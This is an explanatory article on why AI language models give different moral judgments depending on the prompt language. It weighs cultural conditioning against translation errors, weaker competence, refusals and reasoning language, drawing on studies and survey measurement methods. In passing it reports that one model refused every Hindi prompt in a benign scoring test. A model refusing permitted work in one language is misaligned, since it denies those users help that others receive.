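# Why AI models give different moral judgments in different languages, and how to tell language effects from cultural ones

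## What changes when a model is asked a moral question in another language

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer moral questions differently depending on the prompt language, meaning the language of the whole request. A model may blame someone in the English version of a family dispute and excuse the same person in the Chinese version. Researchers have studied this since about 2022 and still disagree about the cause. Using a particular language might lead the model to reflect the values of its speakers, but the difference could also come from a poor translation, or from a model that handles Hindi less well than English.

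In a small test from March 2026, four then-recent models scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 according to how important and positive they are for society. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were translations of one another in four languages, and each result is the mean of 20 samples. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower under Arabic prompts, while Islam, Christianity and religion in general scored higher. This would be expected if models took on the attitudes of a language's speakers. The Chinese results fit that explanation less well, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both gave homosexuality relatively high scores. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech stayed comparatively stable across languages. Sonnet 4.6 gave almost everything 60 to 70, except in Hindi, where it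 refused every time.

The test can't support much more than that, because it covers few topics and only four languages, and a translated prompt may not mean quite what the original meant. The question also doesn't distinguish between a topic being important to a society and being good for it, and a translation may emphasize one or the other. Taking twenty samples reduces the effect of randomness in a model's replies, but not the effect of an odd word in the Arabic prompt, which would influence all twenty. The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones (standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points, against 4.2 for each of the smaller ones), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

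### How one model comes to answer in many languages

Developers build these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text in many languages. The model uses the same numerical parameters for every language, so what it learns from English can affect its answers in Arabic. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most leading models learn predominantly from English text, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) adds that there are also imbalances in what developers optimise the models for. Researchers call languages with little available training text low-resource languages.

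In the second stage, developers tune the model with examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain character. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a public document called the Model Spec, as *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes. Tuning may not work equally well in every language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) raises this possibility, based on an analysis of 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Even after controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, the analysis found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. The conversations were everyday requests for advice or feedback rather than moral dilemmas, and Anthropic does not yet know which properties of its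 training data produce the differences.

### Items, flips and shifts

An item is one question or dilemma that a researcher puts to a model. Parallel items are versions of one item in several languages that should all mean the same thing. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) made parallel items in a fairly typical way. They had GPT-4.1 write 144 English scenarios in which a government restricts a human right, used Google Translate to put these into seven more languages, and translated them back to check the meaning. Most of the eleven models they tested endorsed the restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model by now, had the widest gap, averaging 2.82 on a five-point scale in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Native items avoid translation because people write and judge them in the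 language itself.

When the answer is a verdict, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", change can be measured as a flip rate or a net shift. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes between two conditions. The net shift is the change in the share of items that receive a given verdict.

A model might call five of ten dilemmas wrong in English, then excuse two of those five in Chinese and condemn two others. Four of the ten verdicts have changed, so the flip rate is 40%, but the model still calls five dilemmas wrong, so the net shift is zero. A second model might also call five wrong in English, then excuse four of them in Chinese and change nothing else. Its flip rate is also 40%, but its share of "wrong" verdicts falls from 50% to 10%, a net shift of −40 percentage points. In general, if a share *a* of the dilemmas moves to "wrong" and a share *b* moves away from it, the flip rate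 is *a* + *b* and the net shift is *a* − *b*.

Real models show both patterns. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, collected 847 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One dilemma they describe concerns wealthy parents who won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. When both the story and the model's written reasoning went from English to Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 15.6% of its verdicts on the Reddit disputes and DeepSeek-R1 changed 17.4%. Those look alike. But Claude's share of guilty verdicts barely moved, from 42.7% to 44.8%, while DeepSeek's fell from 43.4% to 31.3%. Working backwards with the formula, Claude became harsher on about 9% of the disputes and more lenient on about 7%. DeepSeek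 became more lenient on about 15% and harsher on fewer than 3%. (The figures are approximate, because the researchers left out replies without a usable verdict.)

Verdicts that shift consistently in one direction, as DeepSeek's do, fit a change of standards better than verdicts that flip both ways. This is weak evidence, though, because a different set of values could well be stricter about some disputes and milder about others. A flip rate also needs a same-language baseline, which is how often the model changes its verdict when the same item is repeated or slightly reworded in one language. If Claude changed 14% of its verdicts between two English wordings, a flip rate of 15.6% between English and Chinese would be very little evidence that switching to Chinese had an effect.

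### How large the gap is

Some tests find little effect. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes. She had human translators put them into five languages and asked three chatbots each question three times per language. Most answers were strikingly similar. ChatGPT gave nearly the same advice in English, Chinese and Arabic to a parent who disapproved of a gay son. There were exceptions, but one that looked cultural did not hold across models. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English, but DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently chose tolerance in Chinese. Piper concluded that people are too quick to give cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

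The size of the language effect seems to depend a good deal on the kind of question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark that measures values through structured scenarios, found that Russian versions moved ten of eleven models slightly in the same direction. Only two of 22 comparisons were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for multiple comparisons. An earlier study by the same team had found larger differences between languages than between models. The team attributes this to the earlier study's one-off questions about attitudes, which appear to make models more sensitive to language. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by giving the same models both kinds of question. If it is right, the 0 to 100 ratings from March 2026 would tend to exaggerate the gap between languages.

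*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) also tested GPT-5.4, so it offers a partial check. The study gave three models ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, and two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). In the relevant comparison, every prompt named the user's country and only the language changed. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more collectivist in the local language, by 0.14 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash became more individualist by the same amount. These shifts are small, and the judges agreed with each other only moderately. Still, because the results differed by model, any claim that "AI becomes more traditional in non-English languages" would need to specify the model.

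*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. The models gave 1.1 million replies about as many as 105 short moral stories in six languages. Each story's score was the share of replies that took one side, from 0 to 1. On average, the same model's scores differed by 0.10 between two languages, and two models' scores differed by 0.15 in the same language. So the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language, at least for English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, which all have plenty of training text. The experiment did not include Arabic or Hindi, where several of the larger gaps appear.

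### Five explanations for the same gap

Five explanations compete, and more than one can be true of the same model:

- Cultural conditioning: the prompt language calls up values that are common in the text its speakers wrote.
- Translation: the translated item asks something different from the original.
- Competence: the model understands some languages less well, and so misses or misreads part of the dilemma.
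- Refusals and answer formats: the model declines more often in one language, or uses the answer scale differently there, even if its judgment is the same.
- Reasoning language: the model reaches a different verdict when it writes out its reasoning in another language.

As a diagram, they all have the same shape:

prompt language → something in between → recorded answer

Changing the prompt language may affect a model's moral judgment through the values that the language calls up, the meaning of the translated words, the model's grasp of them, its habits of refusing and scoring, or the language it reasons in. An experiment that changes only the prompt language and records only the answer can't show which of these were involved.

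Suppose a model gives abortion an average score of 60 in English and 40 in Arabic (these numbers are invented). Perhaps Arabic text expresses more disapproval of abortion, and the model reproduces it. Perhaps the translator chose a harsher word. The model may have overlooked the phrase "for society" and scored something else. Or its written reasoning may have focused on religious law in Arabic and on women's health in English, leading to different scores.

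Refusals can change a model's average score between languages even when its judgments stay the same. Suppose a model gives 20 replies in English, ten of 80 and ten of 40, for an average of 60. In Arabic, it declines to answer in the ten cases where it would have said 80. The ten remaining valid replies, meaning those that fit on the answer scale, average 40.

The causes can also offset each other. A harshly worded translation could cancel out a more permissive attitude, so the language may have made a difference even when the two averages are equal.

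### Why the cause matters

If the Arabic wording is wrong, the solution is to correct it, and the model may need no change. If the model understands Hindi poorly, it needs more or better training in Hindi. If it refuses requests in some languages but not others, its refusal policy needs to change so that it declines the same requests in every language. If the language it reasons in drives its verdicts, the developer could have it always reason in one language, but someone would have to choose that language.

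Culturally conditioned values are a different sort of problem because they may not be a defect, and someone has to decide whether to keep them. OpenAI wants its systems to reflect local norms and values, but says that localisation may change language or tone and never the substance or balance of facts. That rule gives little guidance on moral questions, because people can agree on all the facts of an arranged marriage and still disagree about whether it is right. Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much variation is desirable. In its example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different ideas of how good the plan is.

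Jeripity Venkata worries that models push individualist advice on people in societies that don't share that outlook. Piper replies, in effect, that some answers are right, such as that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, and that a model should give those answers in every language. This argument is worth having only where the values come from the language's speakers. A developer who mistakes a translation error for a cultural value will preserve the error out of respect for the culture.

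### The first experiments

Researchers were studying this question before today's chatbots existed. In March 2022, the pilot study *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* asked whether the norms in the Chinese part of a multilingual model might differ systematically from those in the Portuguese part. Later that year, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues studied the question more fully in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They used XLM-R, an older model that cannot hold a conversation and only turns text into lists of numbers, so they had to infer moral attitudes from those numbers.

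The researchers put verbs with good and bad connotations into ten question templates, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averaged the numbers the model produced for each verb. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the line along which the verbs differed most. A phrase's position on that line, roughly from −1 for bad to 1 for good, was its moral score. They did this in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, using both XLM-R and a separate single-language model for each language. XLM-R's scores correlated fairly well with human ratings in all five languages, from 0.74 in Czech to 0.86 in English and Chinese.

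Tests on film subtitles showed that XLM-R's scores were fragile. It scored the English phrase "Pure poison" at −0.69 and its German equivalent, "Pures Gift", at +0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English word for a present. A model trained only on German scored the German phrase at −0.61. XLM-R also scored "I'll strangle you!" at +0.90 in German and gave very positive scores to any Czech sentence that mentioned a crowbar. German or Czech values are not a plausible explanation for these scores.

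The researchers then compared the models with people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The human samples came from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic and China, and leaned towards educated and left-wing respondents. None of the models reproduced the average human pattern. Their scores varied between languages, but not in ways that cultural differences would predict. Hämmerl and colleagues admitted that they had treated language and culture as roughly equivalent. This is a poor assumption for Arabic or English, since people write both in many countries with different norms.

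## The cultural explanation: a language calls up its speakers' values

People who grew up in Japan wrote most Japanese text, and they write about family duty, sex and religion somewhat differently from Americans. The cultural conditioning explanation starts from differences like these. A language model learns to continue text the way its writers would have, so a question in Japanese should produce the sort of answer Japanese writers give. This can happen even if the model has no values of its own and no information about where the user lives.

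### From training text to verdict

Suppose a woman asks a model whether it would be wrong to move out of her parents' home before she marries. The words that usually follow such a question in the training text depend partly on its language. English text may often go on to discuss rent and independence, while Arabic text may more often discuss the parents' feelings and the family's reputation. A model that predicts both kinds of text well has to treat the two questions differently, and some of that difference may remain when it later gives advice.

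A simple formula shows what this implies, though real models are far more complicated. Let *s*(L) be the share of passages in language L that disapprove of some act, and *s*(all) the share across the whole training collection. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be how heavily the model relies on text in the language of the prompt. The probability *P*(L) that it disapproves when asked in language L is then roughly:

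*P*(L) = *w* × *s*(L) + (1 − *w*) × *s*(all)

The second term is the same for every language, so it drops out when one language is compared with another, M:

*P*(L) − *P*(M) = *w* × [*s*(L) − *s*(M)]

If 70% of Arabic passages about premarital sex disapproved of it, 30% of English ones did, and *w* were 0.25 (all three numbers are invented), the model would disapprove 10 percentage points more often in Arabic. There would be no gap for cruelty to children, which perhaps 95% of passages in both languages disapprove of.

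So the gap should be largest on the questions that divide societies most, and its direction on any one question should be consistent. Two models trained on similar text should shift the same way, because *w* affects the size of the gap but not its direction. The Arabic scores from March 2026 only partly fit these predictions, because the score for gender equality hardly changed even though societies disagree about that too.

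The explanation also predicts that answers will move towards the views of the language's speakers. This further assumes that *s*(L) resembles what speakers think, for which there is some support. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, measured how closely each language's texts associate words for men with careers and words for women with the home. Languages with stronger associations tended to have speakers with stronger implicit biases. The result is a correlation, and Lewis acknowledged in a Carnegie Mellon University summary that critics consider the implicit bias test unreliable.

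A language could also call up values through the model's guess about who the user is. The model might treat an Arabic prompt as a sign that the user is probably an Arab and adjust its advice to suit them, much as it might if the user named a country. Both explanations predict roughly the same results, so we can't tell them apart from a gap between languages.

### Changing the training text

The most direct test of the mechanism is to train a model on more text in one language and see whether its answers change. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, did this with Llama 2, an older model trained on little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate copies of the model on three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web text. They then gave each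 version 144 prompts about China and compared its answers with the original model's.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. The original model called China autocratic when asked in Chinese, and the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese, and to some extent in English.

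Commercial models behave as the formula predicts. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language and had nine research assistants pick the answer that favoured the Chinese government more. They picked the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance. So the gap appeared only where Chinese and English texts disagree.

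This is good evidence that text in a language can shift a model's answers in that language. But it concerns politics, and a model might learn slogans about a party more easily than a view of what children owe their parents. It also weakens the inference from a language's text to its speakers' values. If a government scripts part of what appears in a language, the model may reproduce the government's line rather than the opinions of ordinary people. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English.

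Text in one language can also change how a model handles another. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 very small models that differed only in their training data and random starting points. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages. The researchers measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts between pairs of opposites, such as red and white or individual and collective. In their example, a model that has also learned another language might place a wedding dress nearer to red.

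In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than the English-only models differed from each other, even when both kinds had seen the same amount of English. The measurements are of word associations rather than moral judgments, and the models are very small by current standards. Still, the results suggest that comparing a model's answers across prompt languages can understate what it has picked up from a culture. A model that learned something about duty from Chinese text might express it in English too, in which case its answers in the two languages would not differ.

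### Facts about a culture and judgments by its values

Some of the best evidence that it helps to ask about a country in its own language comes from tests of everyday knowledge. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the language of a question separately from the country it was about. For example, they might ask when children start preschool in China or in the United States, with each question in both Chinese and English. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in seven languages, with 500 questions for each pairing of language and country.

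On questions about China, the models scored an average of 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. On questions about Indonesia, they scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian, but on questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian. Ying and colleagues attribute the Persian result to models such as Bloomz-7B, which were trained on little or no Persian. The gains in Chinese and Indonesian are surprising for models trained mostly on English, and they suggest that the models retrieve some knowledge more easily in the local language.

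Translation could also explain why models did better in the matching language. The questions about China came from a set adapted for Chinese speakers and were translated into English. The questions about the United States started in English, and GPT-4o translated them into other languages. The mismatched version was therefore always the translated one, and a model may have lost points because the translation blurred a question or its accepted answers. A matching language also didn't ensure that models did best on local questions. Asked in Spanish, seven of the eight models still did better on questions about the United States than on those about Spain.

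Ying and colleagues then examined the neurons, or small computing units, of two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, they recorded the most active neurons in English and in the other language, then calculated what share of the other language's neurons were not among the English ones. Where the local language had helped, as with Llama-3-8B in Chinese and Indonesian, this share was generally higher for questions about the local culture. It was lower in several cases where the local language hadn't helped, such as both models in Sundanese. Spanish did not fit the pattern, perhaps because it is so similar to English. These neurons may store the local knowledge, but this is a correlation, and a model might also use more Chinese-only neurons simply because its Chinese answers contain more.

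In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) listed the 1% of a model's neurons most specific to particular languages and the 1% most specific to particular cultures. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not on the list for the matching language, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of neurons are separable to a considerable extent. But the other 43% were on both lists, far more than the roughly 1% expected if the lists were unrelated. Some of this overlap may be trivial, since the cultural material included items in the culture's own language, such as German survey statements for German culture.

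None of this shows that a model bases its moral judgments on the values it can describe. A model can correctly report that many Indonesian parents expect a say in whom their children marry, and still tell an Indonesian woman that the choice is hers. Similarly, a person can read a lot about a religion without adopting its values. Cultural conditioning needs better recall in the local language, because a model can hardly apply norms it can't retrieve. But a model could retrieve them perfectly and still give the same verdict in every language.

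Giving advice is closer to making a judgment. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, gave five small and medium-sized models 20 generic requests, for example for a sleep schedule, a business plan or a week of meals. They made each request in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten replies each time. They then translated the replies into English and had another model label each one as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. The label usually matched the language of the request, even though the requests were meant to contain no cultural information.

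One of them, though, gives the price of a house as "75lacks", from *lakh*, the Indian word for 100,000, which would point towards India in any language. More generally, the labelling model was told to look at idioms and turns of phrase as well as values, and some of that wording could survive translation. No human labels are available to check how often the model was right. The labels also cover more than moral judgments. A Hindi meal plan full of lentils would count as Indian, and so would a Hindi reply that puts parents' wishes first.

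### From "answers vary" to "answers reflect culture"

Studies of moral questions often find that answers differ by language and describe the difference as cultural. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, for example, Aksoy (2024) gave four models the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality (reward according to effort), loyalty, authority and purity. The models rated how well each statement described them, from 1 to 5. They did this 100 times in each of eight languages, using official translations.

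Language had a statistically significant effect on all six foundations. Aksoy took this variation to reflect the models' "adaptability to linguistic and cultural contexts". But the test shows only that the averages differ. A loose translation or poor Farsi could also produce that difference, and repeating the same wording 100 times can't rule out either cause.

The direction of the differences is more informative, and it doesn't support the cultural explanation. Aksoy compared English, French, Spanish and Russian, as the languages of Western, rich and democratic societies, with Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. The grouping is rough, since most Spanish speakers live in Latin America and Russia doesn't clearly fit. Psychologists have usually found that loyalty and purity matter more outside the West, yet all four models scored both higher in the Western languages. Llama 3.1, for example,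 averaged 3.36 for loyalty in the Western languages and 2.67 in the others. One result did go the expected way, with GPT-4o-mini scoring authority 3.81 in the non-Western languages and 3.59 in the Western ones.

Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo, the two smallest models, scored lower in the non-Western languages on all six foundations. They may have used the scale differently in those languages or interpreted the statements less accurately. Either is more likely than speakers of Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese caring less about every part of morality. Aksoy mentions unbalanced training data as a possible cause, alongside cultural context.

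*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) takes the same step. It scored models on the dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. GPT's scores differed significantly between English and Chinese on avoiding uncertainty and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek's differed on long-term orientation and acceptance of unequal power. Most other comparisons showed no significant difference. The researchers considered differences normal, because the models might be aligned with two cultures, and thought a lack of differences was potentially concerning. But we have no reason to prefer the model that varies more without knowing whether its Chinese answers moved towards Chinese views. Farid and colleagues compared moral judgments with the values of native speakers and found only a sparse and inconsistent match.

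### Thinking styles in Chinese and English

Chinese and English provide a fairer test of the cultural explanation, because psychologists have compared Chinese and American people for decades and the expected direction of any difference is known in advance. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found the predicted difference. GPT's answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships with others and were more holistic, meaning that they focused more on context and connections. Its answers in English put more weight on independence and were more analytic. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern.

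Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tried to reproduce this with eight models and 30 to 60 items per experiment, where the original had used as few as four for some tasks. They found no overall effect of prompt language in any of four experiments and concluded that the original tendencies were artifacts of particular models and tasks. Their results are slightly less negative than that, since seven of the 32 comparisons (one per model in each experiment) were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. In one experiment, the prompts in both languages told the models to answer as an average Chinese person, which may have left little for the prompt language to change. Sun and Wang also had to write new items because Lu and colleagues hadn't released theirs, so the two studies didn't test quite the same thing.

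Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, ran a larger set of tasks, this time with images as well as text. They compared an American and a Chinese developer's models (GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 against ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0) in both languages, with 100 replies for each combination. These were some of the differences between the languages, averaged over the models:

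| Measure | Human studies find it higher in | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a drawn landscape | East Asia | 10.71 | 8.91 |
| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | East Asia | 10.06 | 10.90 |
| Blaming a worker's lateness on the group or situation | East Asia | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Blaming it on the worker | North America | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Pairing things by relationship (seagull with sky) | East Asia | 7.10 | 7.04 |
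| Wanting to feel excited | United States | 4.12 | 4.52 |
| Wanting to feel calm | China | 4.72 | 4.93 |

The researchers scored the language effect as matching the human pattern on eight of 18 measures, going against it on seven and absent on three. Answers to the blame questions, the closest of these measures to a moral judgment, shifted as expected, but by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Some of the failures look like differences in style. English prompts raised the wish for both calm and excitement, and the models' English descriptions of their ideal state contained more emotional words of both kinds. ERNIE gave calm the maximum score every time in English, which left no room on that scale to show a preference.

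Prompt language had large but opposite effects on ERNIE's and GPT-4o's scores for pairing things by relationship, so the effects nearly cancel out in the average. ERNIE scored 6.78 in English and 5.30 in Chinese, the opposite of what the cultural explanation predicts. The published averages imply that GPT-4o's score rose from about 7.3 in English to 8.9 in Chinese, as predicted. Claude and Gemini also moved in opposite directions on Jeripity Venkata's personal dilemmas.

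Under the simple formula, two models can shift in opposite directions only if their training texts differ in which language is more holistic or collectivist. That seems unlikely, particularly for ERNIE, whose developer trained it on a lot of Chinese text. A supporter of the cultural explanation could reply that later tuning reversed one model's shift. But then the training text no longer predicts the direction of a model's shift, and someone would have to show what the tuning did in each language.

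## The translation explanation: the translated question asks something else

The cultural explanation depends on the model answering the same question in every language, but translation sometimes changes the question. If the Arabic version of an item describes a worse act than the English version, a model that applies the same standards in both languages should judge the Arabic version more harshly, and so should a bilingual person. The difference in judgments would then not be evidence about the values of Arabic speakers.

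### One question about casual sex

The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable they find various acts, including "having casual sex", from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *LLMs and Cultural Values* used the survey's official translations and reports that some did not quite match. Translated back into English, the German version asks about "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", and the Arabic version about "having sex outside of a formal (marital) relationship".

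Both versions spell out something that the English leaves open. Two single people who spend one night together are having casual sex, but the German wording doesn't clearly cover them, because it describes a habit. The Arabic wording covers them, but also a husband who cheats on his wife and an unmarried couple who have lived together for ten years, whose sex few English speakers would call casual.

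Suppose a model applies the same standards in every language. On an invented set of scores, it gives a one-night stand between single adults a 7, a habit of changing partners a 5, a long unmarried relationship a 9 and an affair a 2. Its English answer would be about 7 and its German answer about 5. Its Arabic answer could fall anywhere from 2 to 9, depending on which relationship it takes as typical. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that German makes the model more conservative.

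An easy way to check this is to ask all three versions in English. If "sex outside marriage" scores as low in English as the official item does in Arabic, the wording is enough to explain the gap. If the Arabic score is still lower, something besides the wording is contributing to the gap.

The researchers left the official translations unchanged, so a model's Arabic answer can be compared with those of people in Egypt, who answered the same wording. A corrected Arabic item would be closer to the English one but would no longer match the Egyptian survey. The wording also affects people's answers, so it may explain part of the difference between Egyptians and Germans on this item.

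### Moral words, tone and answer scales

English uses "wrong" both for a cruel act and for a mistake in arithmetic. Many languages use two words, so a translator has to pick one. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-translated French test item in which the moral "wrong" became *faux* ("false"). In a Slovenian item, the answers "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical.

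Some moral terms have no close equivalent in another language. The Chinese word *xiào* covers what children owe their parents, and its usual English translation is "filial piety", a phrase English speakers rarely use about their own families. A translator can choose a narrower word, an explanation or an odd-sounding term, and any of these could affect the model's judgment.

A translation can also keep the facts but change the tone. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit user who asked whether he had behaved badly by "sleeping with her to break them up". The Polish version used a much coarser verb, although the translating model had been told to preserve the tone exactly. The act is the same, but the man now sounds contemptuous of the woman, and a model could reasonably judge him more harshly.

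Translating the answer scale can also change the results, though less visibly. If "somewhat justified" becomes a phrase closer to "fairly justified", the same opinion may produce a different number. Something similar happens with people. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, a study of a depression questionnaire, found that the points where people moved from one answer to the next differed between the languages on three items. The effect on the total score was tiny. The two groups differed by 1.04 standard deviations using all the items and by 1.03 using only those that worked alike in both languages. A study that asks a model only one question per topic has no other items to dilute the effect.

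### What the usual checks miss

Researchers know that translations can go wrong, but most check them lightly. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reviewed 16 earlier studies with multilingual data and found only one where native speakers had corrected machine translations throughout. That study covered only English and Arabic.

The most familiar check is back-translation, in which someone translates the new version back into the original language and compares the result with the original. This catches missing sentences and reversed meanings, but it can miss a poor word choice. If a translator renders the moral sense of "wrong" as *faux*, which means "false" or "incorrect", it can still come back as "wrong". A good back-translator may also repair a clumsy phrase by guessing its intended meaning.

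Native speakers who edit a translation catch language that is ungrammatical or strange. For *LLMs and Cultural Values*, volunteers checked that each part of a prompt was comprehensible and culturally appropriate. The German question about casual sex is both, so an editor would spot the problem only by comparing it with the English and asking whether one person could answer the two differently.

The same study translated each answer scale once per language and reused it for every question that used that scale. This removes random differences between questions, but if one label is too strong, the error pushes all the answers on that scale the same way.

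Comparing translations by several independent translators can show how much word choice affects the scores. If three Arabic versions of an item get average scores of 3, 5 and 6, a one-point difference from English means very little. But if a language lacks the word, all three translators may choose the same compromise, and the comparison would not reveal the problem. An experiment on reasoning language, described later, includes a check with a second translator for English and Chinese.

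Embedding similarity is an automatic way to compare a sentence with its translation. A program turns each one into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. This is good at telling whether two sentences are about the same thing, but "it was wrong" and "it was not wrong" can also score as very similar. Embedding similarity can also give very different results from another measure of the same translations. Of the ten collections of posts in Skórski's results, those about Hurricane Sandy had the lowest average similarity to their translations, yet they tied for the highest quality score from a model that graded the translations.

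Native items need none of these checks, and they are useful for comparing a model with the people who judged the items. They are much less useful for comparing languages, because the Hindi and English dilemmas are different.

### Testing whether a question works the same way

Survey researchers had this problem long before language models existed. They test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same attitude give the same pattern of answers whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for humans, states the condition formally:

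*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

Here *X* is the answer, *ξ* the attitude and *g* the group. For a given attitude, the expected spread of answers should be the same in every group.

Nobody can observe the attitude directly, so researchers infer it from several items at once. They assume that each person's answer to an item has this form:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + chance

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. The intercept is the average answer from people whose attitude is at the zero point. Researchers then check three things in order:

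1. Same structure (configural invariance): the same items belong together in each language. This fails if the question about casual sex goes with other questions about sex in English, but with questions about cheating and lying in Arabic.
2. Same loadings (metric invariance): a given change in attitude moves the answer by the same amount in each language.
3. Same intercepts (scalar invariance): people with the same attitude give the same average answer to each item. Only now can researchers compare the averages of two groups.

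An invented example shows why the last step matters. Two groups have exactly the same attitudes, but in language B one question describes a worse act:

| How justifiable is it? (1–10) | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 7 | 7 |
| Sex before marriage | 7 | 7 |
| Abortion | 6 | 6 |
| Casual sex | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Speakers of language B appear one point more conservative entirely because of one faulty item. In a 40-item questionnaire, the same fault would move the average by only 0.1.

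Researchers call it differential item functioning when one item works differently for people with the same attitude. To find it, they match people on the other items and check whether they still differ on this one. In the example, people who gave identical answers about divorce, premarital sex and abortion would differ by four points on casual sex. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire* reports a milder real case, in which Danes scored 0.394 points higher on one item than equally distressed Dutch people.

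Such items are common, but they often matter little in a long questionnaire. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function* found four among 35 questions about physical ability, with a negligible effect on total scores. Differences in age, health or culture can also produce such items, according to *Validation and investigation of cross cultural equivalence*, a study of a back pain questionnaire, so they don't prove that a translation is bad.

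Moral questionnaires have a worse record than these medical ones. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2024) tested a scale of morally debatable behaviour from the World Values Survey, using answers from 59,482 people in 44 countries. Invariance failed overall, and averages were comparable only between the North American and Australasian countries. Translation can't be the only reason, because averages weren't comparable across all four English-speaking countries either. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (2023), De Buck and Pauwels found that 1,496 students' answers to a short Dutch version of the questionnaire did not form the five expected groups. Loadings were not equal even between the men and women in this sample.

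The best evidence that the language version matters in itself comes from countries where people answered in more than one language. *Life satisfaction around the world* compared language versions of one short scale within Canada, China, Iceland, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. The versions had the same structure in all six countries but equal intercepts in none, although Canada, China and India came close. Nationality can't explain this, since each comparison was within one country, but people who choose English in India may still differ from those who choose another language.

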